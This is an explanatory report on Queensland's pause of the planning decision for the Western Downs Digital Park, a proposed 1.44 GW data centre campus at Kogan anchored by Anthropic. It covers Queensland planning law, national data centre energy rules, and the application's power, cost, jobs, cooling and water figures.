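# Queensland's pause on the Western Downs data centre planned for Anthropic

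## What was paused, and how large projects are approved in Queensland

The Western Downs Digital Park is a proposed campus of four data centres on grazing land at Kogan, near Dalby, about 250 km west of Brisbane. The developer is the Singapore company Zerra DC. The AI company Anthropic is the anchor tenant, meaning the first large customer, whose lease makes it possible to finance a building. On 27 November 2026 Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, directed Western Downs Regional Council not to decide the development application for 60 business days. He cited the "state interest" and wanted more time to assess the project's economic and environmental effects, including on electricity supply and water security, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). That article describes the order as a 60-day freeze, but Constantin (2026), in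 *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*, cites a Reuters report of 60 business days. Business days fit Queensland's planning law, which counts such periods that way, and a pause of that length pushes any council decision into 2027.

The direction halted an ordinary planning process after public consultation had ended but before the council had made a decision, and nobody has refused the project.

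### What a data centre is, and why its size is in megawatts

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for people elsewhere. In an AI data centre, most of those computers contain specialised processors that train AI models or run finished models for customers. The computers draw power day and night, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that cooling equipment must remove. Much other equipment surrounds the computer halls. For example, a 53 MW project on the NSW Planning Portal, the New South Wales government's register of applications, includes 20 back-up diesel generators, lithium-ion batteries and a substation.

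Developers give the size of data centres in megawatts (MW, millions of watts) because power limits what they can run. Owners replace the processors every few years but keep the grid connection and the cooling plant. The number of processors a site can run at once is roughly its available power divided by the power each one needs. Megawatts are therefore a fair guide to a site's computing, heat and demand on the grid, while floor area is a poor one.

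There are two such figures, however, and news reports often mix them up. The IT load is the power that the computers alone draw. Total facility demand is the power the whole site can draw, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses added, and it is always higher. Engineers call the ratio between them power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

total facility demand = PUE × IT load

At an illustrative PUE of 1.25, a site with 360 MW of computers would draw 450 MW in total. PUE is usually a yearly average, so demand can be higher on a hot afternoon.

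Real Estate Source's *Zerra files plans for $31b data centre campus* lists four buildings of 360 MW each, for a total of 1.44 gigawatts (GW). This figure is IT capacity, so the campus's total power demand would be higher. Oladimeji (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*, reports a 540 MVA substation for the first phase, which would open with one 360 MW building. MVA (megavolt-amperes) is a measure of electrical capacity that equals megawatts only under ideal conditions, so the substation could deliver at most 540 MW, one and a half times the building's IT load. The first phase would not necessarily draw that much, since engineers leave room in a substation for faults and growth.

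The campus would be very large by Australian standards. Constantin, again from Reuters, puts the country's operating capacity at about 1.6 GW across 163 data centres, or roughly 10 MW each. If that figure and the campus's planned capacity both count IT load, the campus would equal nine-tenths of the country's operating capacity. Any one of its buildings would have more capacity than AirTrunk's SYD3 campus in Western Sydney, which has a little over 320 MW. SYD3 was billed as the largest in the Asia-Pacific outside China when it was announced in 2021, according to Craze (2026) in *Zerra DC Files Plans for $32bn Data Centre Campus in Queensland’s West*. The project chose a rural site to move AI computing out of Sydney and Melbourne to where the power is generated, according to w.media's *Zerra plans 1.44GW, AUD 14.5bn data centre campus in Queensland* (2026). Because of that location, the application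 went to a regional council.

### From lodgement to decision

Three levels of government have a say over a project like this. The council can approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. State agencies can bind the council's decision, and the state planning minister can halt that decision or "call in" the application and decide it himself. The federal government can decide whether the project needs full assessment for its effects on nationally protected environmental matters. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reported that the project cleared this check on 25 November.

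Projects in Queensland ordinarily seek approval under the Queensland Government's *Planning Act 2016*. The details below follow the Act as it stood on 29 November 2024, and the Queensland Law Handbook's *Laws Affecting the Environment* (2026), a plain-language guide from May 2026, describes the same sequence. Some development needs no approval, some is prohibited, and the rest is "assessable". In practice, a council's planning scheme, its rulebook for land use, mostly determines which development is assessable. Turning a cattle property into a data centre is a "material change of use", one of the kinds of development the Act covers.

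An applicant may first meet the council to discuss the project. The formal process starts with an application in the approved form, with supporting documents, a fee and, if the applicant does not own the land, the owner's written consent. Zerra's project company, WDDP Pty Ltd, lodged the Western Downs application. Once an application meets these requirements, it is "properly made". Under the Act, the council must assess the project against the planning rules in force on the day the application became properly made. If the rules change before the council decides, it may give the new ones whatever weight it considers appropriate. That discretion could matter at Kogan, because the state is still writing its data centre rules and the application has not been decided.

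The council is normally the assessment manager, which means it runs the process and makes the decision. It can ask the applicant for more information. Other government bodies, called referral agencies, examine the parts of a project that fall within their responsibilities, and the State Assessment and Referral Agency handles nearly all of the state's share of this work. Some referral agencies can only advise, but others can order the council to refuse the application or to attach conditions, which the council must copy into its approval word for word. An agency that misses its deadline is generally treated as having no requirements. The state can therefore stop a project that the council wants, even without a minister's intervention, but it cannot use a referral to force the approval of a project that the council intends to refuse.

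The category of assessment determines how much the council may consider and whether the public has a formal role. In code assessment, the council tests a proposal against written benchmarks and little else. It must approve a proposal that meets all of them, and it can refuse one that falls short only if no condition would fix the problem. Neighbours receive no notice and have no right of appeal. If the council does not decide in time, the applicant can in many cases serve a notice, and the application is then treated as approved.

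In impact assessment, the council still applies the benchmarks, but it may also weigh any other relevant matter except someone's personal circumstances. The Act's examples include whether there is a planning need for the development and whether changed circumstances have made the benchmarks out of date. The applicant must notify the public, a late decision never results in automatic approval, and the council does not have to approve a project just because it complies with the benchmarks. The Queensland Law Handbook notes that, in practice, decision-makers generally take a similar approach to both types of assessment. It says a proposal consistent with the planning scheme will probably succeed, and that the more a proposal conflicts with the scheme, the lower its chances.

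The public must have at least 15 business days to comment on an impact-assessable project, or 30 if the applicant also wants to vary the planning rules for the site. Anyone except the applicant and the referral agencies can send the council a written comment, called a submission. To be "properly made", a submission must arrive on time, include each author's signature, name and address, and state its grounds and the facts supporting them. The Queensland Law Handbook (2026), in its chapter on objections, advises that petitions and form letters are less persuasive than individual submissions from people who have clearly read the application. EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026) reports that the Western Downs application drew 598 submissions, of which 595 opposed the project or asked for a delay.

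The council can then approve all or part of the project, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It must publish its reasons, including how it dealt with the matters submitters raised. Almost every approval comes with conditions, which the law limits. Each condition must be relevant to the legislation the council is applying and a reasonable response to the changes the development will cause. A condition keeping buildings 20 metres back from a creek would easily meet these requirements. It is much less clear how far a regional council could use conditions to manage a project's effect on electricity prices across the state.

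### Who can appeal

After a decision, the dispute can move to the Planning and Environment Court. The applicant can appeal against a refusal or conditions. Members of the public can appeal only against an approval, and only if the project went through impact assessment and they made a proper submission. Each side generally has 20 business days from the decision notice to appeal. If a council refuses a project and the developer appeals, submitters can join the case to defend the refusal. The Queensland Law Handbook advises them to consider doing so in case the council changes its mind during the appeal.

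The court hears the whole matter afresh and decides it on the merits, in effect taking the council's place, rather than only looking for legal mistakes. Work cannot lawfully begin until the appeal period has passed or the court has ruled. Each party usually pays its own legal costs, which lowers the risk for a resident who loses, although the case may still be expensive.

Gadens, an Australian law firm that advises developers, treats these rights as a serious risk for data centre projects. In a note of 25 August 2026, the firm pointed out that anyone who lodges a compliant submission on time can appeal, without having to show any particular harm. Several hundred people may already have the right to challenge an approval of the Western Downs project, depending on how many of the 595 critical submissions were properly made. Judicial review is also available, but the judge examines only whether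 the decision was lawful and fair, not whether it was a good one.

### A use without a category

Gadens found that Queensland planning law had neither a definition of data centres nor an assessment category for them, so councils assess them by analogy, usually as a kind of industry or as a research and technology use. The classification chosen can determine the category of assessment, and therefore the neighbours' rights. Most proposals go through impact assessment because of their scale and possible environmental effects.

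The gap creates problems for both developers and opponents. Benchmarks that a council wrote for other uses make the outcome harder for a developer to predict, and Gadens argues that they also leave an approval more open to the complaint that the council applied the wrong criteria. According to the Queensland Law Handbook, the court will generally protect only those environmental values that a planning scheme or similar instrument recognises. This is a problem for opponents because a scheme written without data centres in mind may contain little about the strain they put on the grid. Angela Prenzler of the community group Western Downs Says Pause told The Queenslander that no level of government has specific legislation to prevent or mitigate the project's impacts. That is a fair description of Queensland's planning law. The council can still consider those impacts, since impact assessment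 lets it weigh any relevant matter, but it has no state standard to measure them against.

Queensland has another way to assess large projects. Its Coordinator-General, an official with special powers over major works, can declare a "coordinated project" and centralise its assessment. No data centre had received that status by late August 2026.

New South Wales took a different approach in 2021. Its planning rules now define a data centre as a place whose main purpose is to "collect, distribute, process or store electronic data using information technology", and class it as high-technology industry. Proposals with a total power consumption above 15 MW (10 MW until June 2023) are "state significant development". The developer applies to the NSW Department of Planning, and either the minister or the Independent Planning Commission decides. Smaller projects worth more than A$30 million go to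 a regional or district panel, and councils decide the rest. The IT load of the four buildings at Kogan would alone be 96 times the state threshold, so in New South Wales the council would not have decided the application.

That route gives developers more certainty and objectors less power. As Gadens' *Data centre planning approvals in New South Wales* explains, the department first specifies what the developer must study, the developer prepares an environmental impact statement, and the public can comment on it before the decision. Objectors can then appeal on the merits only if the project is "designated development", which data centres typically are not. Otherwise, they can only seek judicial review, and must do so within three months.

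Kaye (2025) reported in *An Australian data centre boom is built on vague water plans* that New South Wales had approved all ten data centre applications it had ruled on since 2021. This small count excludes any proposals that developers withdrew before a ruling. Local opposition can still end a project there without an appeal. Constantin notes that the property group Goodman abandoned a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney in September 2026 after residents fought it.

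## Federal and state rules for data centres before the project, to August 2026

Queensland's planning law had no category for data centres, but in 2026 the Australian Government tried to set national terms for them. It started on 23 March with a policy document, *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The expectations apply to new and expanded sites, including very large ones for AI, but not to small local facilities or those that a business runs on its own premises.

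The five expectations are that developers serve the national interest, support the move to clean energy, use water sparingly, train and employ Australian workers, and contribute to local research, for example by giving start-ups computing time on favourable terms. The energy expectation is the most demanding. Under it, a new data centre should not push up power prices, and its developer should secure new clean generation or storage to offset the centre's demand, pay its share of the cost of power lines, and help the grid by using electricity more flexibly.

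The law firm HWL Ebsworth noted in *Australia's new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag* that the expectations are not legally binding. The government's leverage was that federal regulators would give priority to proposals that closely matched the expectations, and none to energy-intensive ones that did not. Developers without priority could wait longer for federal approval, but the expectations gave regulators no new power to refuse a project.

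### The proposal to match consumption with new renewable power

Work on a binding version started on 8 May, when the federal, state and territory energy ministers met. They asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the electricity market's rules, how governments could require data centres to offset all their demand by investing in renewable generation and "firming". Firming means capacity such as batteries or gas plants that can supply power when the wind drops or the sun sets. Queensland was reluctant from the start. RenewEconomy's *Energy policy divide deepens as one state withholds support* described the state as once again declining to support key market reforms. Its energy minister, David Janetzki, told The National Account that his government expected more details before committing to any national proposal.

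Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, turned the idea into a promise of legislation. He proposed a legal obligation on "the next generation of large-scale data centres" to:

- underwrite new power supply;
- pay their full share of grid connection costs, so that none reached homes or other businesses;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
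- build new renewable generation, and firming to go with it.

A joint statement the same day by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, added a duty to reduce power use when the grid needs it. The duty applied only to new, large data centres, but the ministers did not say how many megawatts counted as large. A data centre company can underwrite a wind or solar farm without owning it, since a long-term contract to buy the output can be enough to get the farm financed.

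An obligation of this kind counts total energy over a period and does not require a data centre to run on renewable power at every moment. For example, a data centre drawing a steady 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours in a year, and a solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need a capacity of about 400 MW to produce the same amount. The farm would generate far more than the data centre needed at noon but nothing at midnight, when the data centre would run on whatever else was supplying the grid, including coal. Some accounts left out this distinction. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) described the plan as requiring all new AI data centres to run on renewable energy instead of coal and gas, and Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie described it to the Queensland Parliament in similar terms.

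The AEMC's advice, *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), set out how the offset could work. Each year, a new data centre would hand over certificates for the electricity it had used the previous year. The certificates would come from new renewable generators, although the AEMC suggested that governments might accept certificates from older generators while developers built new ones. The data centre would owe certificates separately for different parts of the day, so cheap midday solar could not cover its evening consumption. Generation or storage on its own site would reduce the number it owed. Governments could require certificates from the same state, but the AEMC warned that this could raise costs if the cheapest renewable power was elsewhere.

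Certificates alone would not ensure enough power on a windless evening, so the AEMC also recommended a contract obligation. Each new data centre would have to show the energy regulator that it had contracted enough dependable supply to cover its load, some of it from new generators and storage. Data centres that fell short would face fines and be among the first to lose power in a shortage. Gas could count as dependable supply unless ministers excluded it, and states could opt out of the contract obligation. The remaining recommendations were compulsory registration with the market operator and easier grid connections for data centres that agreed to use power flexibly or locate beside generators. The AEMC called its analysis preliminary and did not settle on a size threshold.

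### Queensland and the Northern Territory refuse

The energy ministers considered this advice on 28 July. Most agreed to pursue rules requiring data centres to offset their demand with new renewable generation in the state where they are built. A jurisdiction could opt out if, for example, it was too small to host that generation. The ministers also agreed to prepare changes to the market rules for September. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed both steps as well as the planned federal legislation, and Queensland dissented from the meeting's entire communiqué, according to W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements* (2026). The territory had its own reason to object because it was promoting data centres that run on local gas, including a proposed 2 GW precinct.

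The effect of the two governments' refusal was unclear. Stan (2026), in *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*, reported that the plan needed unanimous support, which would have given each state a veto. But by 25 August the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, had indicated that the federal government would legislate whether or not the states agreed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*. Dan Tehan, the federal opposition's energy spokesman, suggested that Bowen might rely on the corporations power, the part of the constitution that lets the federal parliament make laws about trading, financial and foreign companies. A law reaching that far into state energy systems could be challenged in the High Court.

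On the morning of 26 August, before the national cabinet met, the federal industry minister, Tim Ayres, played down the risk of a constitutional fight (*Interview with Tom Crowley, ABC Radio National, Breakfast*). He argued that few data centre companies would build sites that ran only on gas, because buyers of gas turbines faced a five-year wait and the companies wanted to start sooner. This was a fair point about new gas plants, but it did not apply to Queensland's existing coal and gas power stations.

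### Prices, emissions and the choice of fuel

The federal government's first concern was household bills. Bowen put data centres' share of Australia's electricity use at about 2%, rising to 6% by 2030 and 10% by 2050, according to Energy Networks Australia (2026), which represents the companies that run the grid. If supply does not keep up, data centres and households compete for the same power and the price rises. Officials responded with a principle they called "causer pays", under which whoever creates the new demand funds the new generation. The other concern was emissions, because without new generation, existing coal and gas stations would run harder to meet the extra demand. Ayres argued that wind and solar, backed by gas and storage, were also the cheapest system to build. He wanted one national standard to prevent a "race to the bottom" among states competing for projects.

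Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, wanted rules that did not favour any fuel. "We should choose the energy mix, not a minister in Canberra," he told the state parliament on 25 August, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026). He argued that coal, gas and renewables together gave the state plenty to offer. The state government owns power stations and the transmission and distribution networks, and Crisafulli said this control over the energy mix would help it attract data centres. Bleijie linked this position to the state's Energy Roadmap, which keeps coal plants open for longer alongside smaller pumped hydro schemes and renewables.

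The evidence on investment in August was mixed. Data centre companies had told the AEMC that they preferred incentives to mandates, but that fast approval, construction and connection mattered most to them. A state with power stations already running could offer that speed. However, a report for the industry body Data Centres Australia found that big technology companies were under growing pressure to cut the emissions from the electricity they buy, and that the chance to do so was one of Australia's attractions. Coal power would not suit companies trying to cut those emissions.

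The argument over fuel also obscured a separate one over new supply. Prices depend largely on whether generation grows along with demand, while emissions depend on which fuel provides it. A rule requiring new generation of any kind could have protected households and still allowed gas. Crisafulli's case went further, because it relied partly on existing power stations. Public ownership lets the state decide how to use those stations but does not increase their capacity. Supplying a large data centre from them without raising prices would therefore require a surplus lasting years.

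### What national cabinet agreed on 26 August

The prime minister and the state and territory leaders met as national cabinet in Sydney that day. They agreed that large data centres have significant effects on energy, water and land use that governments need to manage (National Cabinet, 2026). The federal government would work with the states on "consistent mandatory standards" in those three areas and intended to legislate in early 2027. Its law would complement state planning and approval processes without duplicating them, so councils and state governments would still decide individual applications.

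The communiqué contains no renewable energy requirement. At the press conference afterwards, Albanese said Queensland was in a different position because the public owns its power system, and that "if there is surplus" it could be available to data centres. He promised that the legislation would reflect this flexibility. He also said the federal government could act under the corporations power, which confirmed Tehan's guess and meant the concession was a political choice. *Data Centre Renewable Rules Face Fresh State-Federal Clash* (Lau, 2026) reports that Bowen later clarified that gas could firm renewable supply and that state-owned fossil fuel generators could apply to be a data centre's main source of electricity.

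Queensland therefore won more than a choice of fuel. The main purpose of the July proposal had been to add supply, but a data centre that bought surplus power from a state-owned coal station would add no renewable generation to the grid, and possibly no generation at all. Tehan said Albanese had "clearly been rolled". The Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young accused the government of allowing more gas and pollution.

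The exemption was still only a spoken assurance. Information Age reported that the national rules would not force Queensland or the Northern Territory to mandate renewables, whereas Lau wrote only that the legislation might not include a mandate. Lau's wording is closer to the leaders' communiqué, which neither required renewable power nor exempted anyone from it. In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, the lawyers Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) stressed that nine governments now backed mandatory national standards, which had until then been a federal policy.

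Water and siting caused much less trouble. The Northern Territory's chief minister, Lia Finocchiaro, said her government supported a nationally consistent approach to both. The communiqué has no detail on either, so the only specific commitments came from Albanese's July speech. Data centres would have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed, and they would not compete with new housing for land. The leaders' text on data centres does not mention housing or household power bills, although Albanese told reporters that the laws would protect power prices and put data centres "in the right places". The housing promise was aimed more at cities than at rural sites such as the cattle property at Kogan.

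### Queensland bars data centres from its fast track

On the night of the national cabinet meeting, the Queensland Parliament passed a law that makes it easier for favoured projects to get through government processes. Its short name refers to critical minerals, but it can cover many kinds of infrastructure and industry. The minister can declare a project a "State strategic project" if it is essential to the state for economic, environmental or social reasons, or if it would contribute significantly to the government's objectives.

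According to Gadens, strategic project status allows the minister to direct other decision-makers to take a project's importance to the state into account, and the government to make regulations that change, within limits, how state laws apply to the project. The developer can also gain access to other people's land, and the state can compulsorily acquire land for the project after at least six months of negotiation in good faith. A strategic project would still need its development approval, which those regulations cannot override.

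Data centres cannot have this status. Bleijie, who was in charge of the bill, proposed the exclusion as one of 12 late amendments. The Queensland Parliament's *Record of Proceedings* (2026) shows that time for debate had run out, so members voted on all 12 together without discussing them at that stage, and passed them 51 to 39. The amendment defines a data centre as any structure that its operator uses "wholly or mainly" to supply computing power, store electronic data or run computer networks for users. It excludes those operated for research and development, for a commercial purpose, or for any other purpose the government adds by regulation.

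The words "wholly or mainly" set a test of main use, with no threshold in megawatts or floor area. Gadens gives the example of an advanced factory with its own computers on site, which could still become a strategic project because the computing only supports its manufacturing. That reasoning does not apply to the Western Downs Digital Park, because computing is the purpose of all four buildings and the developer would run them commercially. A data centre that the government ran for its own non-commercial purposes might fall outside the exclusion unless a regulation covered it.

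The campus's application therefore had to go through ordinary planning assessment. Bleijie could not use the new law to press the council or other agencies on the project's behalf, and Zerra could not use it to obtain neighbouring land. The exclusion did not prohibit data centres or affect the minister's separate powers under the Planning Act, which he used in November. The same amendment excludes large solar farms, wind farms and batteries that need a social impact assessment, but does not mention gas-fired power stations.

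Gadens reads the exclusion as a sign that the government expected data centres to follow a standard approval route while it worked out suitable rules, which it was still doing when the pause began. That caution is consistent with Crisafulli's position at national cabinet, where he had asked for control over energy and local decisions and had not promised developers quick approval. New South Wales, by contrast, commits to assessing projects within 75 days if they meet its standards on matters such as new water and energy supply, under guidelines that Infrastructure NSW (2026) announced in August.

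### No federal law by the time of the pause

There was still no federal legislation when Bleijie paused the Western Downs decision on 27 November. In September, in *Getting it right* (2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for public comment on AI training and large data centres. The standards would apply above 30 MW, with a further threshold at 100 MW, according to *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026). If those figures are right, every building at Kogan would be well above both thresholds. On 6 October the headline of International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) still referred to the "net-generator rules" from the July proposal.

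In August, Albanese said he expected draft legislation by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December, and the plan to legislate in early 2027 was unchanged. The August communiqué did not say how the standards would treat a project already seeking approval. Their effect on the campus depends largely on whether a "new" data centre means one without planning permission, one not yet built, or one not yet connected to the grid.

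## The application of August 2026: site, buildings, cost, cooling and water

Western Downs Regional Council received the application on 16 August 2026, according to Sean. Zerra DC, through its project company WDDP Pty Ltd, asked to build four data centres, each with an IT load of 360 MW, on a 725.5-hectare cattle feedlot at 1933 Dalby-Kogan Road. The buildings would total about 195,000 square metres of floorspace, and Zerra would build them in four stages. The application also covers a temporary village for up to 1,500 construction workers and an on-site concrete plant.

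WDDP applied under "research and technology industry" because no data centre category was available. The proposal is subject to impact assessment, according to w.media, which gave the fullest account of the planning documents.

Zerra belongs to the investment firm AGP, according to Data Center Map's directory entry *Western Downs Digital Park*. The campus would be a major expansion for both companies. Its four buildings at Kogan would have 1,440 MW of capacity, while AGP's *Digital* page lists 920 MW secured across the firm's three data centre businesses, mostly as of September 2025. Zerra's other Australian proposal is a six-building campus at a former Ford factory in Campbellfield, Melbourne, which Craze values at A$1.1 billion. That project is also at an early stage. The Victorian Department of Transport and Planning received the application in April 2026, according to its *Ministerial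 permit* page. A Queensland planning approval attaches to the land, so another company could build the Kogan campus if Zerra sold the project.

### A site next to a major substation

Wambo Cattle Company owns the land and agreed to the application. The campus would replace the company's feedlot, which has room for 24,000 cattle.

Zerra chose the property partly for its power connections. The Braemar transmission substation is about 600 metres to the south and operates at both 275 and 330 kilovolts (kV). A 275 kV line crosses the western part of the property, and a 330 kV line runs about 600 metres south of it. Lines at these voltages carry bulk power between regions, and a new one can take many years to plan and build. Supplying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, and the energy lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current. Supplying 360 MW takes roughly 760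 amps at 275 kV but 6,300 amps at 33 kV. Zerra would therefore take power at high voltage through its own switching stations, step it down to 33 kV at substations on the campus, and send it the last short distance through underground cables.

Several power stations are also close by. The gas-fired ones include Braemar 1 and 2, Darling Downs and Daandine, which is 1.6 km away. Craze notes that the coal-fired Kogan Creek station is next to the site. Zerra plans to draw power in phases from nearby generation and the transmission network, but it would still need supply contracts and a grid connection.

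The property is in the Kogan East Special Industry Area, which the council's planning scheme sets aside for major industry that needs to be well away from homes and other sensitive uses. This zoning helps the application, but it is less relevant to objections about electricity and water use, which would have effects well beyond the industrial area.

Rural land also gives Zerra plenty of room. The Conversation's *Can Australia build one of the world's largest data centres?* describes the proposed 1 GW Mamre Road campus in Sydney as six four-storey buildings on a site the size of 52 rugby fields, or about 50 hectares. The Kogan property is more than ten times as large. The four data centres would cover less than 3% of it even if all their floorspace were at ground level.

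### Four buildings, or six

The documents differ on how many buildings the campus would eventually have. The main planning, economic and transport reports describe four, as does the developer's federal referral. An infrastructure report by the engineering firm HDR describes an electrical design for six buildings of 360 MW each, or 2.16 GW in total. Real Estate Source treats the extra two as a possible expansion. W.media asked Urbis, a consultancy working on the application, whether they were a later phase or a mistake, and did not report an answer. The highest published figure for the campus's power demand, 3.24 GW in Howland (2026), *Australia's largest data centre waved through enviro approval*, appears to come from the six-building design. The project now before the council has four buildings, and Zerra would presumably need further permission to build more.

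Sources also differ on floor area. The planning application gives a total of 195,000 square metres, or almost 49,000 for each of the four buildings. Oladimeji, drawing on the project's website, gives 36,000 for each building, or 144,000 in total. The application's figure may include supporting space that the website leaves out.

On either figure, each building would have far more capacity than any existing data centre in the region. Beef Central, a cattle industry news site, mentions one data centre operating in inland Queensland, at Wellcamp near Toowoomba, with a maximum capacity of 7.5 MW. A single Kogan building would have 48 times that capacity.

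The first stage would include one data centre, its substation and battery-backed equipment to condition the power supply. At the peak of construction, the project would generate about 200 light-vehicle and 230 heavy-vehicle movements a day, including some for oversized loads such as transformers and cranes. Some bulk materials could arrive by rail at a private siding in Dalby, about 35 km away, if Zerra reached an agreement to use it.

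PlanningAlerts' *1933 Dalby-Kogan Road Kogan QLD* page lists a separate application to the council for "major electricity infrastructure" at the same address. The listing does not name the applicant, so any link to the campus is uncertain.

### A$14.5 billion or A$31.9 billion

News reports give two costs for the campus. The application's economic assessment puts construction at A$14.5 billion excluding goods and services tax, or about A$16 billion with it. The other figure is A$31.9 billion, which Real Estate Source describes as the reported value at full build-out. Many outlets round this to A$32 billion, and an Australian Associated Press story that The Queenslander ran on 1 December misprinted it as "$32 million".

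The tax accounts for only A$1.45 billion of the A$17.4 billion gap. Building six data centres instead of four, at the same cost each, would bring construction to about A$24 billion including tax, still about A$8 billion short of the A$31.9 billion figure. The larger figure may include computers and other equipment that the assessment excluded from construction. Data Center Map calls it a potential "investment", which would fit that reading, but none of these reports gives a breakdown. The A$14.5 billion is therefore the safer figure for the cost of the buildings and works in the application, and the A$31.9 billion is best read as an unexplained estimate of total investment.

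### Jobs and economic output

Urbis, which prepared the economic assessment for the developer, estimated that construction would directly employ about 1,500 people and that the project's spending would support a further 2,120 jobs elsewhere. Once complete, the campus would have about 1,400 workers on site and support another 2,100 jobs. Urbis estimated that it would then add about A$760 million a year to Queensland's gross value added, which is the value of what businesses produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it.

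These forecasts depend partly on assumptions from the project team, including a construction period of four to six years. The forecast of indirect jobs is the least certain, because some of those workers would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Gross value added also includes profits, some of which would leave the state.

The mayor, Andrew Smith, gave different job numbers in The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026): more than 2,000 during construction and, from what the council had been told, 1,000 or more permanent jobs. He added that the council could not approve or refuse the project based on the number of jobs.

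Relative to construction cost, the Urbis estimate of permanent jobs at Kogan is similar to the forecast for another large data centre. Urbis estimates 1,400 jobs on A$14.5 billion of construction, or about 97 per billion dollars. The NSW Government's *Southern Hemisphere’s biggest data centre gets the green light* gives 265 operating jobs for a A$3.1 billion data centre at Marsden Park in Sydney, or about 85 per billion. Both job figures are forecasts, and the two costs may not cover the same things.

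The application's traffic forecast is hard to reconcile with 1,400 workers on site. The forecast for the finished campus is only 120 vehicle movements a day: 86 by light vehicles, 30 by heavy vehicles and four by buses. Traffic studies usually count each one-way trip as a movement, so 43 light vehicles and two buses would arrive each day. Even with five people in each light vehicle and 50 on each bus, they would bring only 315 people. Shift work would reduce the number travelling on any one day, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Many of the jobs may not require daily attendance, or the economic and transport consultants may have assumed different workforces.

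The temporary village would have room for all 1,500 direct construction workers, which suggests that Zerra expects to bring in much of the workforce from outside the district.

### How the cooling would work

At full load, the four buildings would release about 7.4 kilowatts of heat for every square metre of floorspace, as much as three or four household fan heaters. How a data centre removes its heat largely determines how much water it uses, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), an American policy paper. Many large data centres use evaporative cooling, in which some of the water turns to vapour and carries the heat into the air. This works well, but the operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates.

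By a rough calculation, removing all the heat from the computers in one building at Kogan by evaporation would take about 13 million litres of water a day at full load. The computers would produce about 31 million megajoules of heat a day, and evaporating one litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. The nearest piped water supply is about 15 km from the site, and Zerra does not intend to rely on town water.

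Its design uses closed loops and air cooling instead. The planning consultancy Quod described a common version in a letter supporting a data centre in Slough, England. Fans blow hot air from the computer halls across coils filled with cold water, which absorbs the heat. Pipes carry the warmed water to chillers, large refrigeration units that move the heat into a refrigerant. Other fans cool the refrigerant with outdoor air, and the chilled water returns to the halls. Because the same water recirculates, the system needs only small top-ups for leaks and maintenance after the first filling. Zerra's equipment may differ in detail, but the principle is the same.

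"Air-cooled" can also be misleading, because it describes how heat leaves the building, not necessarily how it leaves the processors. According to a company description on the website of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, traditional air cooling cannot remove the heat from the powerful processors used for AI. The data centre it describes can also bring liquid directly to the chips or immerse the computers in it. Zerra could use similar liquid cooling at Kogan without evaporating any water, as long as the liquid stayed in a closed loop and released its heat to the outdoor air.

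The main disadvantage of air cooling is that chillers and fans generally use more electricity than evaporative cooling, particularly on hot afternoons, when the outdoor air absorbs heat less readily. An air-cooled campus would save water at the site but need more power from the grid on days when other customers also run their air conditioners. Generating that power can also use a lot of water. The Water Foundation cites an estimate that power for American data centres consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, more than ten times what the centres used directly. The amount for Kogan would depend on which power stations supplied the campus and how they were cooled.

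Zerra promises "100 per cent" air cooling on its website, but w.media describes the application as proposing "primarily" air-cooled technology. The difference matters because even occasional evaporative cooling on very hot days could use far more water than the rest of the campus, so the council may want a condition ruling it out.

### Water for construction, filling and daily use

W.media reports the application's water estimates in kilolitres (kL, 1,000 litres) and megalitres (ML, one million litres). The totals below for four buildings are four times the figures for one.

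| Use | One building | Four buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Filling and flushing the cooling loop, once | 26.9 ML | 107.6 ML |
| Daily use in operation | 16.5 kL | 66 kL |
| Annual use at that daily rate | 6.0 ML | 24.1 ML |
| Annual use as reported | 4.8 ML | 19.2 ML |

Craze gives 16.5 kL a day and 26.9 ML for the whole centre, but w.media and Real Estate Source both give those figures for a single building. The per-building reading fits the documents better and makes the campus total four times as high.

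At 16.5 kL a day, water use over 365 days would be 6.0 ML, but the reported annual total is 4.8 ML. W.media does not explain the difference. The daily amount consists of 10.6 kL of drinking-quality water and 5.9 kL of lower-quality water. If a building used the first on 250 working days a year and the second every day, the total would be 4.8 ML. The consultants may have calculated it this way, but the published accounts do not confirm it, and the assumption would be odd for a site that runs all year. The 6.0 ML figure is safer for planning.

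Both figures are very low for a data centre of this size. The industry's usual measure is water usage effectiveness, the litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of electricity the computers consume. At full load, a Kogan building would use about 0.002 litres per kilowatt-hour. Pollock (2025) reported in *NSW govt greenlights Southern Hemisphere's largest data centre* that the Marsden Park project has a target of 0.01. Staff may account for much of the water at Kogan. Divided among a quarter of the 1,400 workers, the drinking-quality supply would be about 30 litres per person a day, which is plausible for kitchens, bathrooms and cleaning.

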